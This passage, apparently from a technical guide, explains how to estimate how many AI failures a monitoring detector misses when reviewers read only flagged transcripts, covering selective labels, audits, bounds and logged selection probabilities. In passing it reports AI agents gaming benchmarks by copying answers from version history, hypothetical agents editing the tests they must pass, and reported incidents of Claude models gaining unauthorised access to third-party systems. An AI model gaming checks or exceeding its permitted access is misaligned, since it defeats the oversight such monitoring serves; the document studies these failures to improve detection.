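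Some weighting schemes aren't meant to estimate performance in deployment, though their results are easy to misread that way. *Correcting Performance Estimation Bias in Imbalanced Classification with Minority Subconcepts* (Maxson, Corizzo and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme that weights small kinds up so that they influence the score about as much as large ones. In its illustration, the rare class has two kinds, and a classifier catches 95% of the kind that makes up 90% of the class but only 10% of the other. Ordinary recall is 86.5%, while weighting the two kinds equally gives 52.5%. For the candidate in the running example, equal weighting would give 57.5%, well below its true recall of 76%. The lower figure is a useful warning about subtle failures, but it doesn't estimate how many failures the candidate will catch.

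The method can be used without knowing the kind of every test example. A separate classifier, trained on examples with known kinds, estimates the probability that each test example belongs to each kind, and the example's weight is the probability-weighted average of the kinds' weights. A developer could use deployment shares in the same formula. On one collection of tabular datasets, the ordinary score had a correlation of 0.95 with performance on the largest kind and 0.19 with performance on the smallest. With predicted weights, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.44. The p-values imply that the collection had only about eight datasets, so the exact figures matter less than the direction of the change.

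### Kinds that are absent

When the sample has no examples of some kinds of failure, a developer can at best put bounds on the candidate's overall recall. If those kinds might make up 10% of failures and the candidate's recall is 76% on the rest, its overall recall is between 69%, if it misses all of the unseen failures, and 79%, if it catches them all.

A careful search can miss a whole group of cases. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems in three incidents, which it found by scanning about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity evaluations. The scan relied on an AI agent to find transcripts in which Claude could have had internet access, and the agent missed a set of them. Anthropic came across that set in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR, scanned it, and found a fourth incident.

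Detectors also miss behaviour that their instructions don't describe. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a transcript excerpt from a coding benchmark in which an agent looked up the correct answer in the project's version history. The model described this as a routine investigation step. It identified the problem only after they gave it a report describing the exploit.

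The tool Hodoscope looks for unusual behaviour without a description of what counts as wrong. It splits agents' runs into single actions, has a language model summarise each one, and places similar summaries close together on a map. It then highlights the areas where one group of runs, such as those of one model, has many more actions than the others. A person reads a few actions from each highlighted area and decides whether they are a problem.

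The detector revealed a previously unreported flaw in Commit0, a benchmark that asks agents to rewrite code removed from a project. The project's history still contained the removed code, and some agents copied it. After the maintainers deleted the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each.

Zhong and colleagues estimate that a reviewer using the tool needs to read 6 to 23 times fewer actions to find the first confirmed problem than one sampling at random. On Commit0 that meant reading one action instead of about six, which saves little work. On ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that agents can pass only by cheating, it meant four instead of 91. Adding descriptions of the tool's findings to weaker judges' instructions raised their AUC, the chance that a judge ranks a bad case above a good one, by up to 6.5 points.

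Hodoscope relies on differences between groups, so a failure that every model makes equally often would not stand out. It picks whichever action scores highest on distinctiveness and distance from those already read, so these actions have no known selection probability and can't be weighted to estimate a failure rate. Once a reviewer has recognised a new kind of failure, the developer still needs a random sample to find out how common it is.

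## Reviewing only what was flagged

In the running example, reviewers spend nearly half of their reading on the audit of unflagged outputs, 9,892 of 20,682 transcripts, and find about two failures. Suppose the developer therefore drops the audit and has them read only the 10,790 flagged transcripts.

When a developer reviews every flagged transcript and no others, each unflagged transcript has a selection probability of 0, so its weight would be 1/0, which is undefined. The developer may never notice, because the formula uses only the weights of reviewed transcripts, which are all 1, and it gives a total of 800 failures. In Horvitz and Thompson's proof, the selection probability cancels, so each transcript contributes its label on average, but a transcript with no chance of selection contributes zero whatever its label is. The estimate would be 800 whether the unflagged transcripts held no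 failures or half a million.

The ratio form is no better, because the 7.4% failure rate it gives is actually the detector's precision. Estimated recall is 800 out of 800, or 100%, as it would be for any detector if reviewers read only what it flagged.

### Selective labels and verification bias

Computer scientists call this the *selective labels* problem, in which labels exist only for the cases that an earlier decision chose for review. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the difficulty as evaluating a system on data collected under the decisions it is meant to improve. In the common example of bail, a judge can see every defendant's criminal history but finds out whether a defendant reoffends before trial only after releasing them. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised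 the problem for machine learning in 2017 and showed that it can severely limit what anyone learns about alternative decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues also worked on it in a 2018 study.

Bail is in some ways an easier case than a detector with a fixed threshold, because judges differ. One may release a defendant whom another would have detained, so some labels exist for most kinds of defendant. With a fixed threshold, no transcript that scores below it gets a label.

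Medical researchers knew the problem much earlier as *verification bias*. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only if the result is above a threshold, such as 4 nanograms per millilitre, so they know little about how many men with lower results have cancer.

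Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983. As *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains, it takes the share of verified patients who have the disease and uses it to work out how many unverified patients should have it. With the audit back in place, the running example goes like this:

1. Reviewers find failures in 2 of the 9,892 audited transcripts.
2. At the same rate, the 979,318 unflagged transcripts that nobody read contain 198 failures.
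3. The total is 800 + 2 + 198 = 1,000, so recall is 80%.

Inverse-probability weights gave the same answer. The correction assumes that, among cases with the same test result, the chance of verification doesn't depend on whether the disease is present. Doctors might break that assumption by ordering biopsies for men with low PSA and a family history of cancer. Those men probably have cancer more often than others with low PSA, so the correction would overstate the number of cancers the test missed.

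It also needs some verified cases for each test result. Without the audit, the first step would divide 0 failures by 0 transcripts. Adding detectors doesn't solve this. The PSA-style correction has a version for three screening tests, which uses the rate for each combination of results. If a developer runs three detectors and reviews whatever any of them flags, seven of the eight combinations have labels. The eighth, in which no detector raises a flag, has no labels, and it contains the failures that all three detectors miss.

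Even with an audit, a correction based on two failures is unreliable. The simulation study on verification bias concludes that the standard methods are inadequate when there are few false negatives (cases the test misses). In the running example, there is a 13% chance that the audit finds no failures, in which case the corrected recall would be 100%.

### Bounds from flagged transcripts alone

Without labels for the unflagged transcripts, the developer can still find the range of possible answers by filling in the missing labels in the two most extreme ways. Econometricians associate this approach with Charles Manski, who wrote about selectively observed data in 1989.

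| Quantity | If every unflagged transcript is sound | If every unflagged transcript is a failure | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 0.08% | 99.0% | 0.1% |
| Recall | 100% | 0.08% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 1.0% | 100% | 1% |
| Precision | 7.4% | 7.4% | 7.4% |

The failure rate lies between 0.08% and 99%. That range is 98.9 percentage points wide, which equals the share of transcripts that nobody read, so reading the flagged transcripts more carefully can't narrow it.

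Even when the bounds are wide, a developer can sometimes tell which of two detectors is better. Suppose a stricter version of the detector stops flagging 4,990 of the false alarms, still flags all 800 failures, and flags nothing new. Whatever the unflagged transcripts contain, the stricter version has the same recall and a lower false-positive rate, so the developer can adopt it without knowing the recall of either version.

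Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, work out a much more general version of this idea. They compare algorithms, such as those that decide who gets a loan, on the error in each of two groups and the gap in how the groups fare. An algorithm is on the *fairness-accuracy frontier* if no other does at least as well on all three measures and better on one. They make no assumption about why some labels are missing. Their test applies to classification error and a gap measured by how often each group gets each decision. It checks whether any labelling of the unlabelled cases would put the algorithm in use on the frontier. If none would, they construct a single alternative that has lower error for both groups and no larger gap, whatever the missing labels are.

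Comparing two algorithms is hard because both must be evaluated using the same values for the missing labels, and the simple bounds on recall don't account for this. In the stricter-detector example, each version's recall could be anywhere from 0.08% to 100%, and those two ranges alone would suggest that nobody can tell which is better. Liu, Molinari and Velez have proved their results but have not yet applied them to real data.

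### Assumptions that narrow the bounds

To narrow the range without reading more transcripts, a developer has to assume something about the unflagged ones. Suppose five of the 1,000 lowest-scoring flagged transcripts are failures.

| Assumption | Failure rate | Recall | How it could be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08% to 99% | 0.08% to 100% | |
| Unflagged transcripts fail no more often than flagged ones (7.4%) | 0.08% to 7.4% | 1.1% to 100% | The detector scores a common kind of failure as safe |
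| Unflagged transcripts fail no more often than the lowest-scoring flagged ones (0.5%) | 0.08% to 0.57% | 14% to 100% | Same, but a smaller group of such failures is enough |
| The overall failure rate is at most 0.2%, as it was for the previous model | 0.08% to 0.2% | 40% to 100% | The new model fails more often |
| Recall is 90%, as measured on planted failures | 0.089% | 90% | Planted failures are easier to catch than real ones |

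The assumption in the second row is mild but nearly useless for judging a detector. The last row gives a single figure, which is wrong because of spectrum bias in the test. The flagged data are consistent with every row, so the developer can't use them to tell which assumption has failed.

Liu, Molinari and Velez also give conditions under which the range shrinks to a single answer. One is that labels are missing at random, meaning that selection depended only on the recorded attributes. The other is *strict overlap*, meaning that the chance of having a label is above some fixed positive number for every kind of case.

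A developer who reviews only flagged transcripts can't have both overlap and labels that are missing at random. If the attributes include the flag, labels are missing at random, but overlap fails because no unflagged transcript has a label. If the developer leaves the flag out, overlap may hold, but labels aren't missing at random because failures are more likely than sound transcripts to have them. Applying the flagged transcripts' failure rate to all transcripts would give an estimate of about 74,000 failures, when there are 1,000.

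### How large an audit has to be

Reviewing a random sample of unflagged transcripts gives each of them a known chance of review, which makes the weights finite. Even if the sample contains no failures, it gives a useful upper bound on the failure rate among unflagged transcripts.

Suppose reviewers read 9,892 random unflagged transcripts and none is a failure. If a share $q$ of all unflagged transcripts were failures, the chance of this result would be about $(1-q)^{9892}$. The largest $q$ for which that chance is at least 5% is about $3/9892$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the *rule of three*, which says that after $n$ random cases with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about $3/n$. Here the limit is 0.03%, or about 300 of the 989,210 unflagged transcripts, so recall is at least 800 out of 1,100, or 73%, at the same confidence level.

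If an audit reads a share $a$ of the unflagged transcripts and finds no failures, the upper limit on missed failures is about $3/a$. This limit depends on the sampling rate and hardly at all on the number of unflagged transcripts. The next table also shows the lower limit on recall when the detector misses 200 failures and the audit finds the expected number of them.

| Share of unflagged transcripts read | Transcripts read | Recall floor if the audit finds none | Expected finds | Recall floor with that many finds |
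|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 989 | 21% | 0.2 | |
| 1% | 9,892 | 73% | 2 | 56% |
| 5% | 49,461 | 93% | 10 | 70% |
| 10% | 98,921 | 96% | 20 | 73% |

A 0.1% audit will probably find no failures, so the developer will learn very little from it. A 1% audit will probably find at least one. If it finds two, the best estimate of recall is 80%, but the developer can only be confident that recall is above 56%. A 10% audit would raise that lower bound to 73%. A 5% audit that found nothing would be good evidence of high recall, but this would almost never happen with a detector that misses 200 failures.

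The rule of three only works for a random sample. If reviewers read the 9,892 unflagged transcripts with the highest scores, where failures seem most likely, and found none, they could conclude nothing about the other 979,318 without assuming that failures become rarer as the score falls. That assumption can fail if the classifier has a blind spot, which is a kind of failure it gives low scores. The developer can sample high-scoring transcripts at a higher rate, but every unflagged transcript still needs some chance of being selected.

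### Setting the threshold from the audit

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) uses spot checks to adjust a detector while it is running. An AI system makes a stream of decisions, each with a confidence score. An auditor reads every decision that scores below a threshold, plus a random share of the rest, and corrects every error found. The aim is to keep the share of errors that escape the auditor at a target $\alpha$.

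After each decision, the threshold changes by

$$\eta\,(1 - \pi - \alpha)\,\frac{e H}{\pi}$$

where $\pi$ is the chance that the auditor read this decision (1 below the threshold, and the spot-check rate $\gamma$ above it), $H$ is 1 if the auditor did read it, $e$ is 1 if it was an error, and $\eta$ sets the step size. The division by $\pi$ is the usual inverse-probability weight.

In the running example, suppose the target miss rate is 20% and the spot-check rate is 1%. Each failure found below the threshold lowers the threshold by 0.2 steps, and each one found by a spot check raises it by 79 steps, which sends more decisions to the auditor. The 800 flagged failures lower it by 160 steps, and the two found by spot checks raise it by 158. The threshold barely moves, as it should, because the detector already misses the target 20% of failures.

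Gibbs and colleagues prove that the average share of errors escaping audit differs from the target by at most

$$\frac{1/\eta + 1/\gamma}{n}$$

where $n$ is the expected number of errors. They need no assumption about where the errors come from, and the guarantee holds even if an adversary times errors in response to past audits. It also holds if the confidence scores are poor, though the auditor would then have to read more. They do assume that the auditor recognises every error.

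However, the guarantee is weak when failures are rare. For 1,000 failures, a spot-check rate of 1% and a step size of 0.01, the limit is 20 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from 0 to 40%. A single failure found by a spot check would also raise the threshold by 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the auditor would have to read nearly everything for a while. A step size of 0.001 avoids such jumps but raises the limit to 110 points, which rules out nothing. With 50,000 failures, the original spot-check rate and step size would give a limit of 0.4 points. Gibbs and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and propose a different error measure for sparse errors.

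They also give a second method that attains the best achievable audit rate in the long run. In experiments on screening harmful requests to language models, annotating text and labelling data, their methods kept errors under control with substantially less human review than the alternatives they tried.

### Retraining on the detector's own flags

Developers retrain detectors as new reviewed data arrive. If reviewers read only flagged transcripts, the old detector determines which failures the new one can learn from.

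Suppose 50 of the 200 missed failures are of a kind that the detector never flags, such as an agent editing the tests it was supposed to pass. Reviewers see none of the 50, so the new training set has no examples of them labelled as failures. The new detector will probably not flag this kind of failure either, so the next round of review will miss it too, even though recall measured on the reviewed cases will be 100% every time.

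*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) analyses this loop mathematically. *Performative prediction* is the study of models that change the population they make predictions about. For example, loan applicants may adjust their finances to suit a lender's scoring model. Earlier work had shown that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if the population doesn't react too strongly and the loss function is well behaved. That result assumes there is a label for everyone, but a lender learns whether applicants repay only if it accepts them.

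They use a small example to show how badly this can go. Nine-tenths of applicants have a feature $x = -1$, the rest have $x = 1$, and all of them would repay. The model scores each applicant $\theta x$, with $\theta$ between 0 and some maximum, and the lender accepts scores of zero or more. If the lender knew every outcome, retraining would give $\theta = 0$, which accepts everyone. But if it deploys a model with any $\theta$ above 0, it accepts only applicants with $x = 1$. All of them repay, so retraining pushes $\theta$ to the maximum, and the lender keeps rejecting the 90% of applicants with $x = -1$, who would also have repaid. The maximum can be any size, so the retrained model can be arbitrarily far from the right one. The applicants' behaviour never changes, so the missing labels alone cause the error.

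The example is contrived, since a model that could also learn an overall repayment rate might have avoided the problem. But the example still proves that retraining on accepted cases is not guaranteed to work in general.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose training on the worst case instead. The lender uses real labels for accepted applicants. For rejected ones, it needs a lower and an upper limit on the chance of repayment, and it trains on a loss that is at least as large as the expected loss for any chance between them. The retrained model then stays within a bounded distance of the model that full labels would give. For logistic regression, that distance after one round is at most a constant times

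$$E\big[(1 - O)\,(u - l)\big]$$

where $O$ is 1 for a case with a label and 0 otherwise, and $u$ and $l$ are the two limits. In words, the guarantee weakens with the share of unlabelled cases and with how little anyone knows about them. The procedure might not converge, but it stays near the right model. Data from earlier rounds can narrow the limits if the chance of repayment for a given applicant doesn't change much between models. In experiments on lending, the method closely matched retraining with complete labels.

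For the running example's detector, the expression is 0.989 if the developer knows nothing about unflagged transcripts. It would be 0.0003 if every unflagged transcript had at most a 0.03% chance of being a failure. The rule of three gives that limit only for the average over all unflagged transcripts, and the theorem needs a limit for each kind of transcript. The 50 test-editing failures could all be in a small group of transcripts where the chance of failure is far higher.

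A random audit will eventually find them. A 1% audit has a 39% chance of including at least one of the 50 in each million transcripts, and a 92% chance of including at least one after five million. The developer can then search for that kind of failure and add examples to the training set.

### When missing labels reverse the ranking

Selective labels can do worse than leave a blind spot. They can teach a model that safe-looking cases are the dangerous ones.

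Suppose reviewers read every transcript with suspicious text, and 10% of those are failures. They also read 100 transcripts with harmless-looking text because the users' account history was alarming, and 50 of those are failures. Another 9,900 harmless-looking transcripts, with 50 failures among them, go unread. A model trained on the reviewed transcripts, using only their text, will learn a 50% chance of failure for harmless-looking text and 10% for suspicious text. The true rate for harmless-looking text is 1%, so the model ranks the two groups in the wrong order.

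*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* examines this effect in heart patients. Doctors may send a patient with a normal electrocardiogram (ECG) for invasive tests because of symptoms or blood results, so among tested patients a normal ECG can be associated with disease. In the simulation, 70% of disease cases left no trace in the model's inputs. The model's AUC among untested patients was 0.378, worse than the 0.5 expected from random guessing. Weights based on the true testing probabilities raised it to 0.638.

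Weighting by the true probabilities worked because every simulated patient had at least a 5% chance of being tested. If some group had never been tested, there would have been no patients from it to weight.

The study then used real emergency department data from 2,437 visits that led to cardiac catheterisation and 65,854 that led to neither catheterisation nor a stress test. Three ECG models were trained to predict which catheterised patients would need a stent or bypass. Their AUC was 0.740 to 0.770 among catheterised patients and 0.381 to 0.478 among untested patients, for whom the outcome was a major cardiac event within 30 days. Because the outcomes differ, selection may not account for the whole drop.

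The choice of label mattered a great deal. Models trained at another hospital, where every patient in the data had undergone an invasive heart scan, gave these AUCs for major cardiac events among the first hospital's untested patients:

| Condition the model learned to predict | Usually visible on an ECG? | AUC among untested patients |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack from a blocked artery | Yes | 0.709 |
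| Any acute coronary syndrome | Mixed | 0.517 |
| Unstable angina | Often not | 0.310 |

Among untested patients, 34.3% of those in the lowest tenth of unstable-angina scores had events, compared with 5.7% of those in the highest tenth. The study attributes this reversal to selective testing, which fits the simulation, but there is another possible cause. About 15% of the patients in the training data had had heart attacks, and most of them would have counted as negatives for unstable angina. A model could learn that signs of a heart attack point away from unstable angina, and it would then rank heart-attack patients low even without selection. The same model also did worse than chance at predicting cardiac events among catheterised patients (AUC 0.402).

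### When the auditor is another model

Developers with a lot of traffic may want a second model to do the auditing. In the layered system that OpenAI described in October 2026, a model-based reviewer comes straight after the activation probes. OpenAI evaluates the system with tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which people try to defeat the system. The recorded incidents and simulated attacks cover only failures that somebody has already noticed or thought of. An audit of current traffic can find others if it includes a random sample of what the first layer let through.

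Suppose a developer with a similar system used the running example's detector as the first layer and passed a random 5% of the transcripts it didn't flag to a model-based reviewer. The reviewer would get 49,461 transcripts containing about ten failures, each representing 20 among all the unflagged transcripts. Humans could remove the reviewer's false alarms by checking everything it flags, but the estimate of recall would still depend on how many of the ten failures it catches.

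| Failures the reviewer catches | Estimated failures missed by the detector | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 80% |
| 5 | 100 | 89% |
| 2 | 40 | 95% |

A reviewer that misses more failures makes the detector look better, and any errors the two share inflate estimated recall further. If nobody checks the reviewer's flags, the estimate can instead be too low. With a 1% false-positive rate, the reviewer would raise about 495 false alarms, which would count as 9,890 missed failures and lower estimated recall to about 7%.

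Failures that both layers miss still have zero probability of being selected for human review. The developer can fix this by having humans read a random fifth of the transcripts passed to the reviewer, regardless of the reviewer's verdict. This sample is 1% of all unflagged transcripts, or about 9,892, so each sampled transcript has a weight of 100.

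## Recording selection probabilities

The weight of 100 in that design comes from two sampling rates, one in twenty and one in five. An analyst who uses the verdicts six months later needs both rates, and they are missing if the file holds only transcripts and verdicts.

### Why the draw is the time to record it

The argument for storing a selection probability with every reviewed output has four steps.

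1. The valid weight for a reviewed output is one divided by its selection probability. Class weights and feature weights are special cases.
2. That probability depends on the detector, the threshold and how many transcripts reviewers had time to read, and all three change.
3. The reviewed outputs alone don't reveal it.
4. So the developer has to store it when drawing the sample.

Storing the detector's flags at the time of the draw is safer than rerunning the detector later, because the detector may have changed. Suppose the team has retrained it since the draw, and the new version still flags the 800 failures but also flags one of the two that the audit found. An analyst who relies on the new flags gives that transcript a weight of 1 instead of 100, and the estimated number of failures drops from 1,000 to 901. Rerunning the old version works only if the developer has kept the model, its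 threshold and the exact text it scored. Even then, it cannot recover how many transcripts the reviewers completed in a given week.

If a file lists 800 failures among the flagged transcripts and two among 9,892 audited ones, but nobody recorded the audit rate or the volume of traffic, the probability that a transcript was selected for audit can't be calculated from those counts.

| If the audit rate was | Unflagged traffic | Failures missed | Recall |
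|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98,920 | 20 | 98% |
| 1% (true) | 989,200 | 200 | 80% |
| 0.1% | 9,892,000 | 2,000 | 29% |

All three rows produce the same file. A count of the unflagged traffic would show which row is right, so the fourth step has an exception. A developer who keeps a full record of the unreviewed outputs doesn't need stored probabilities. But that record has to include everything the selection rule used, and one extra number per reviewed transcript is much less to store.

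### Logged probabilities in advertising

Advertising and recommendation companies had to deal with this earlier. A website that shows a user one advertisement finds out whether the user clicked on it, and never finds out about the ads it didn't show. To judge a new rule for choosing ads from old logs, which researchers call *off-policy evaluation*, the company randomises some of its choices and records four things each time: the context $x$ (what it knew about the user), the action $a$ (the ad it showed), the outcome $r$ (click or no click), and the probability $p$ with which it chose that ad. Agarwal, Bird and colleagues (2016), in *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt*, give the standard estimate of how a new rule $\pi$ would have done:

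$$\hat{V}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\mathbf{1}\{\pi(x_i) = a_i\}\; r_i}{p_i}$$

The indicator keeps only the cases in which the new rule would have made the same choice as the old system, and dividing by $p_i$ weights each one to also represent cases in which the old system chose something else. If a site showed ad B to a random 10% of 10,000 visitors and got 30 clicks from them, the estimated click rate for always showing B is 30 × 10 / 10,000, or 3%. This is Horvitz and Thompson's formula again. A review queue is the same problem with two actions, read and don't read.

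*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) reports an experiment on Microsoft's search engine Bing, where an ad needs a minimum score to appear above the search results. For each page, the engine multiplied the minimum scores by a random number, usually between 0.52 and 1.74, and stored that number. From 22 million pages, the researchers estimated what would have happened under other minimum scores. They also lowered the minimum scores by about 18% on a second group of pages, and the measured results closely matched the estimates. The randomisation had no significant effect on clicks or revenue, though it slightly increased the number of ads per page.

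A developer could randomise a detector's threshold in the same way. With a usual threshold of 0.5 and Bing's distribution of multipliers, a transcript that scores 0.4 has about a 28% chance of review, and one that scores 0.25 has about a 1.5% chance. One that scores 0.1 has a chance of about one in ten million. This gives useful probabilities near the threshold but not far below it, so the developer would still need an audit.

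In *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods*, Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) released 103 million ad impressions from the advertising company Criteo, which they describe as the first public dataset of its kind with accurately logged probabilities. For every banner, Criteo recorded the features of all the products it could have shown, the products it did show, the probability of that selection, and any clicks. It used the same selection rule and feature definitions throughout. To save space, it later discarded 90% of the impressions without a click, and it published that rate so that analysts could count each remaining unclicked impression ten times.

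Some selection rules have no simple formula for the selection probability. The Japanese fashion retailer ZOZO used one that draws a random click rate for each item from a distribution based on past clicks, then favours the items with the highest draws. Saito, Matsutani and colleagues (2020), in *Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline*, computed the probabilities by simulating the rule many times with the parameters in force during collection, which the company had kept. The same approach would work for a review queue whose rule is too complex to solve analytically, if its settings were saved.

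### Errors in the log

A recorded probability can be wrong. Agarwal and colleagues, who built a service that chooses news stories for MSN, list errors that they had met in practice or considered likely. To measure the effect of each error, they introduced it into a random 80% of a day's data and trained a rule on the result. They then compared the performance predicted from the faulty data with the performance on the remaining 20%. With correct data, the two always agreed to within 5%.

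| Error | Gap between predicted and later performance | Equivalent in a review queue |
|---|---|---|
| Editors override 10% of the choices, and the log pairs their choice with the old probability | 3.0 times | A manager adds transcripts by hand and they carry the audit's 1% |
| The system's choice ends up among the learner's inputs | 8.7 times | A classifier gets "a reviewer opened this" as a feature |
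| The user's history changes between the choice and the analysis | 1.2 times | Account history updates after the draw |
| A feature disappears from the data | 2.4 times | A database drops the topic label |
| Clicks on some popular articles arrive before the rest | 1.3 times | Verdicts on clear cases come back before verdicts on hard ones |

They recommend recording the context, the action and its probability when the decision is made instead of assembling them afterwards. To handle delayed outcomes, they use a fixed waiting period, so that every case has had the same time for its outcome to arrive. A review team can do the same by analysing only transcripts drawn at least, say, 30 days ago.

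### Stripe's blocked charges

The payments company Stripe gives every charge a fraud score and blocks those above a limit, so the missing labels are for high-scoring charges. Stripe learns that a charge it allowed was fraudulent when the cardholder eventually disputes it, but it never learns whether a blocked charge was fraudulent. In the 2018 talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat explains that Stripe therefore couldn't measure its model's performance in production, and that the next model was worse because it had to train on data from which the old model had already removed most of the fraud.

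The first solution was to let through a random 5% of the charges that the model would have blocked. Manapat illustrates it with invented numbers. Of 1,000,000 charges, 900,000 score below the limit of 50, and 10,000 of those are fraudulent. The other 100,000 score above 50. Stripe lets 5,000 of them through, and 4,000 of these are fraudulent. Each of the 4,000 stands for 20 charges, so the model caught about 80,000 of about 90,000 fraudulent charges, a recall of 89%. Precision is 4,000 out of 5,000, or 80%. For training, each of the 5,000 gets a weight of 20 and every other charge a weight of 1.

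A flat 5% wastes money, because a charge that scores 100 is almost certainly fraudulent and letting it through teaches the company little. Stripe therefore made the probability fall as the score rises, with many charges let through just above 50 and perhaps one in 1,000 or 10,000 at a score of 100. Manapat describes this as spending a fixed budget for deliberate fraud losses where the model is least certain. The system stores the charge's ID, its score, the probability of letting it through, what the model alone would have done, and what the system did. Four charges from the talk's example show how the weights then work:

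| Score | Chance of being let through | Outcome | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | Legitimate | 1 |
| 45 | 1 | Fraud | 1 |
| Between 50 and 62 | 0.25 | Legitimate | 4 |
| 65 | 0.2 | Fraud | 5 |

With a limit of 50, the blocked charges have a total weight of 9, of which 5 is fraud, so precision is 56%. All fraud has a total weight of 6, so recall is 83%. The same four rows can be used to evaluate limits that Stripe never used. A limit of 62 would give 100% precision and 83% recall, and a limit of 40 would give 60% precision and 100% recall. The same table can also be used to evaluate any number of new models, whereas an ordinary live test compares one model with another. Manapat credits the idea to advertising research from Microsoft and Facebook.

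According to the talk, Stripe makes one random decision for each payment session, because a thief whose card is declined tries again and the repeated attempts are not independent cases. If a user sends the same harmful request to a chatbot ten times, or an agent splits one task into fifty transcripts, the developer should likewise make one random decision for the whole conversation or task and give everything in it the same probability. Very low probabilities also made Stripe's figures jump whenever a single charge with a weight of 10,000 entered or left the 90-day window. The next section covers this variance.

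### Pinterest's daily sample

Pinterest's system for measuring policy violations, which has run daily for over a year, draws its whole sample by unequal probabilities. Dobi and colleagues give each item $j$ a sampling weight

$$w_j = C_j^{\,\nu}\,(s_j^{\,\gamma} + \epsilon)$$

where $C_j$ is the number of views the item got that day and $s_j$ is its risk score. (This weight makes selection more likely. It is not the inverse-probability weight, which comes later and works in the opposite direction.) The exponents $\nu$ and $\gamma$ set how strongly views and risk influence the draw. Both are 1 in production, and setting $\gamma$ to 0 would ignore the risk score. The constant $\epsilon$ is the floor that keeps an item with a score of almost zero selectable. If an item has no score yet, the system gives it a typical one, such as the day's median, so that new content stays in the pool.

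The system has to sample from tens of millions of items without holding them all in memory. For each item it draws a random number $U_j$ between 0 and 1, computes a key $-\log(U_j)/w_j$, and keeps the items with the $m$ smallest keys, where $m$ is the day's labelling budget. It also stores $\tau$, the largest key that made the cut. An item enters the sample if its key is at most $\tau$, which happens when $U_j$ is at least $e^{-w_j\tau}$, so its selection probability is approximately

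$$\pi_j \approx 1 - e^{-w_j \tau}$$

For illustration, take $\tau$ = 0.0001, $\epsilon$ = 0.001 and three items with 1,000 views each.

| Risk score | Sampling weight | Selection probability | Inverse-probability weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 501 | 4.9% | 20 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 0.11% | 910 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.01% | 10,000 |

Without the floor, the last item could never enter the sample. The cutoff $\tau$ depends on everything else that users viewed that day, so nobody could compute it later from the sampled items' views and scores alone. Storing $\tau$ once per day solves this for the entire sample.

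A language model labels the sampled items, and the system estimates the share of views that went to violating content. In the simpler version, which treats the $m$ draws as independent with probabilities $p_j = w_j / \sum_k w_k$, the estimate is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\sum_i C_i Y_i / p_i}{\sum_i C_i / p_i}$$

with $Y_i = 1$ for a violation. The confidence interval comes from how much the weighted residuals $e_i = (C_i Y_i - \hat{\theta} C_i)/p_i$ vary from one draw to the next. The standard error is approximately the standard deviation of these residuals, divided by $\sqrt{m}$ and by the average of $C_i/p_i$ over the sample.

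The dashboard shows the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. In three policy areas, with 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, the system can reliably detect week-to-week changes of 5% to 6.5% relative to the usual level. When a larger shift triggers an alert, the team relabels the same items and has experts check the violations that most influenced the estimate before accepting that anything has changed.

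Each run also stores the sampled items with their weights, their views broken down by country, age and place on the site, and the versions of the policy, prompt and labelling model. The breakdown lets the team compute a separate rate for, for example, search results in one country without drawing a new sample. When the model that produces the risk scores changes, the team computes the estimate with both the old and new scores and checks that the two estimates agree within the margin of error.

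### Fields for a review queue

A developer setting up a queue for AI outputs can combine these practices.

| Field | Use |
|---|---|
| IDs of the output and of its conversation or task | Keeps related outputs together as one unit |
| Time of the draw | Matches the output to the traffic it came from |
| Detector version, score and threshold at the draw | Shows why the output had the probability it had |
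| Selection probability | Supplies the weight |
| Random number, or the seed that generated it | Lets somebody else repeat the draw |
| Route into the queue: flag, audit, complaint, added by hand | Separates random draws from personal choices |
| Size of the group that the draw was made from | Allows the checks below |
| Features as they stood at the draw | Avoids later updates |
| Every later stage, its rule and the chance of passing it | Corrects for losses after the draw |
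| Verdict and its date, or "not reached" | Separates a sound transcript from an unread one |

A transcript can be selected by more than one route. If it has a 1% chance through the general audit and an independent 5% chance through a sample of medical conversations, its overall probability is 1 − 0.99 × 0.95, or 5.95%. Transcripts that somebody added by hand have no known selection probability. For these, the analyst can check the stored random number and count the transcript in the estimate only if that number would have selected it anyway.

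### Losses after the draw

Criteo's discarded impressions were easy to correct because the company chose the 10% itself. A review queue loses transcripts in less orderly ways.

*Deduplication* removes near-identical transcripts so that reviewers don't read the same thing twice. Suppose 50 unflagged transcripts are copies of one another. If the developer removes duplicates before the draw, the remaining transcript represents all 50, so its weight has to be 50 times as large. If the developer removes them after the draw, the weights of the dropped copies should be added to the weight of the kept one. For example, if the audit drew two copies with a weight of 100 each, the kept copy gets a weight of 200. In both cases, the developer has to record how many copies each transcript replaced.

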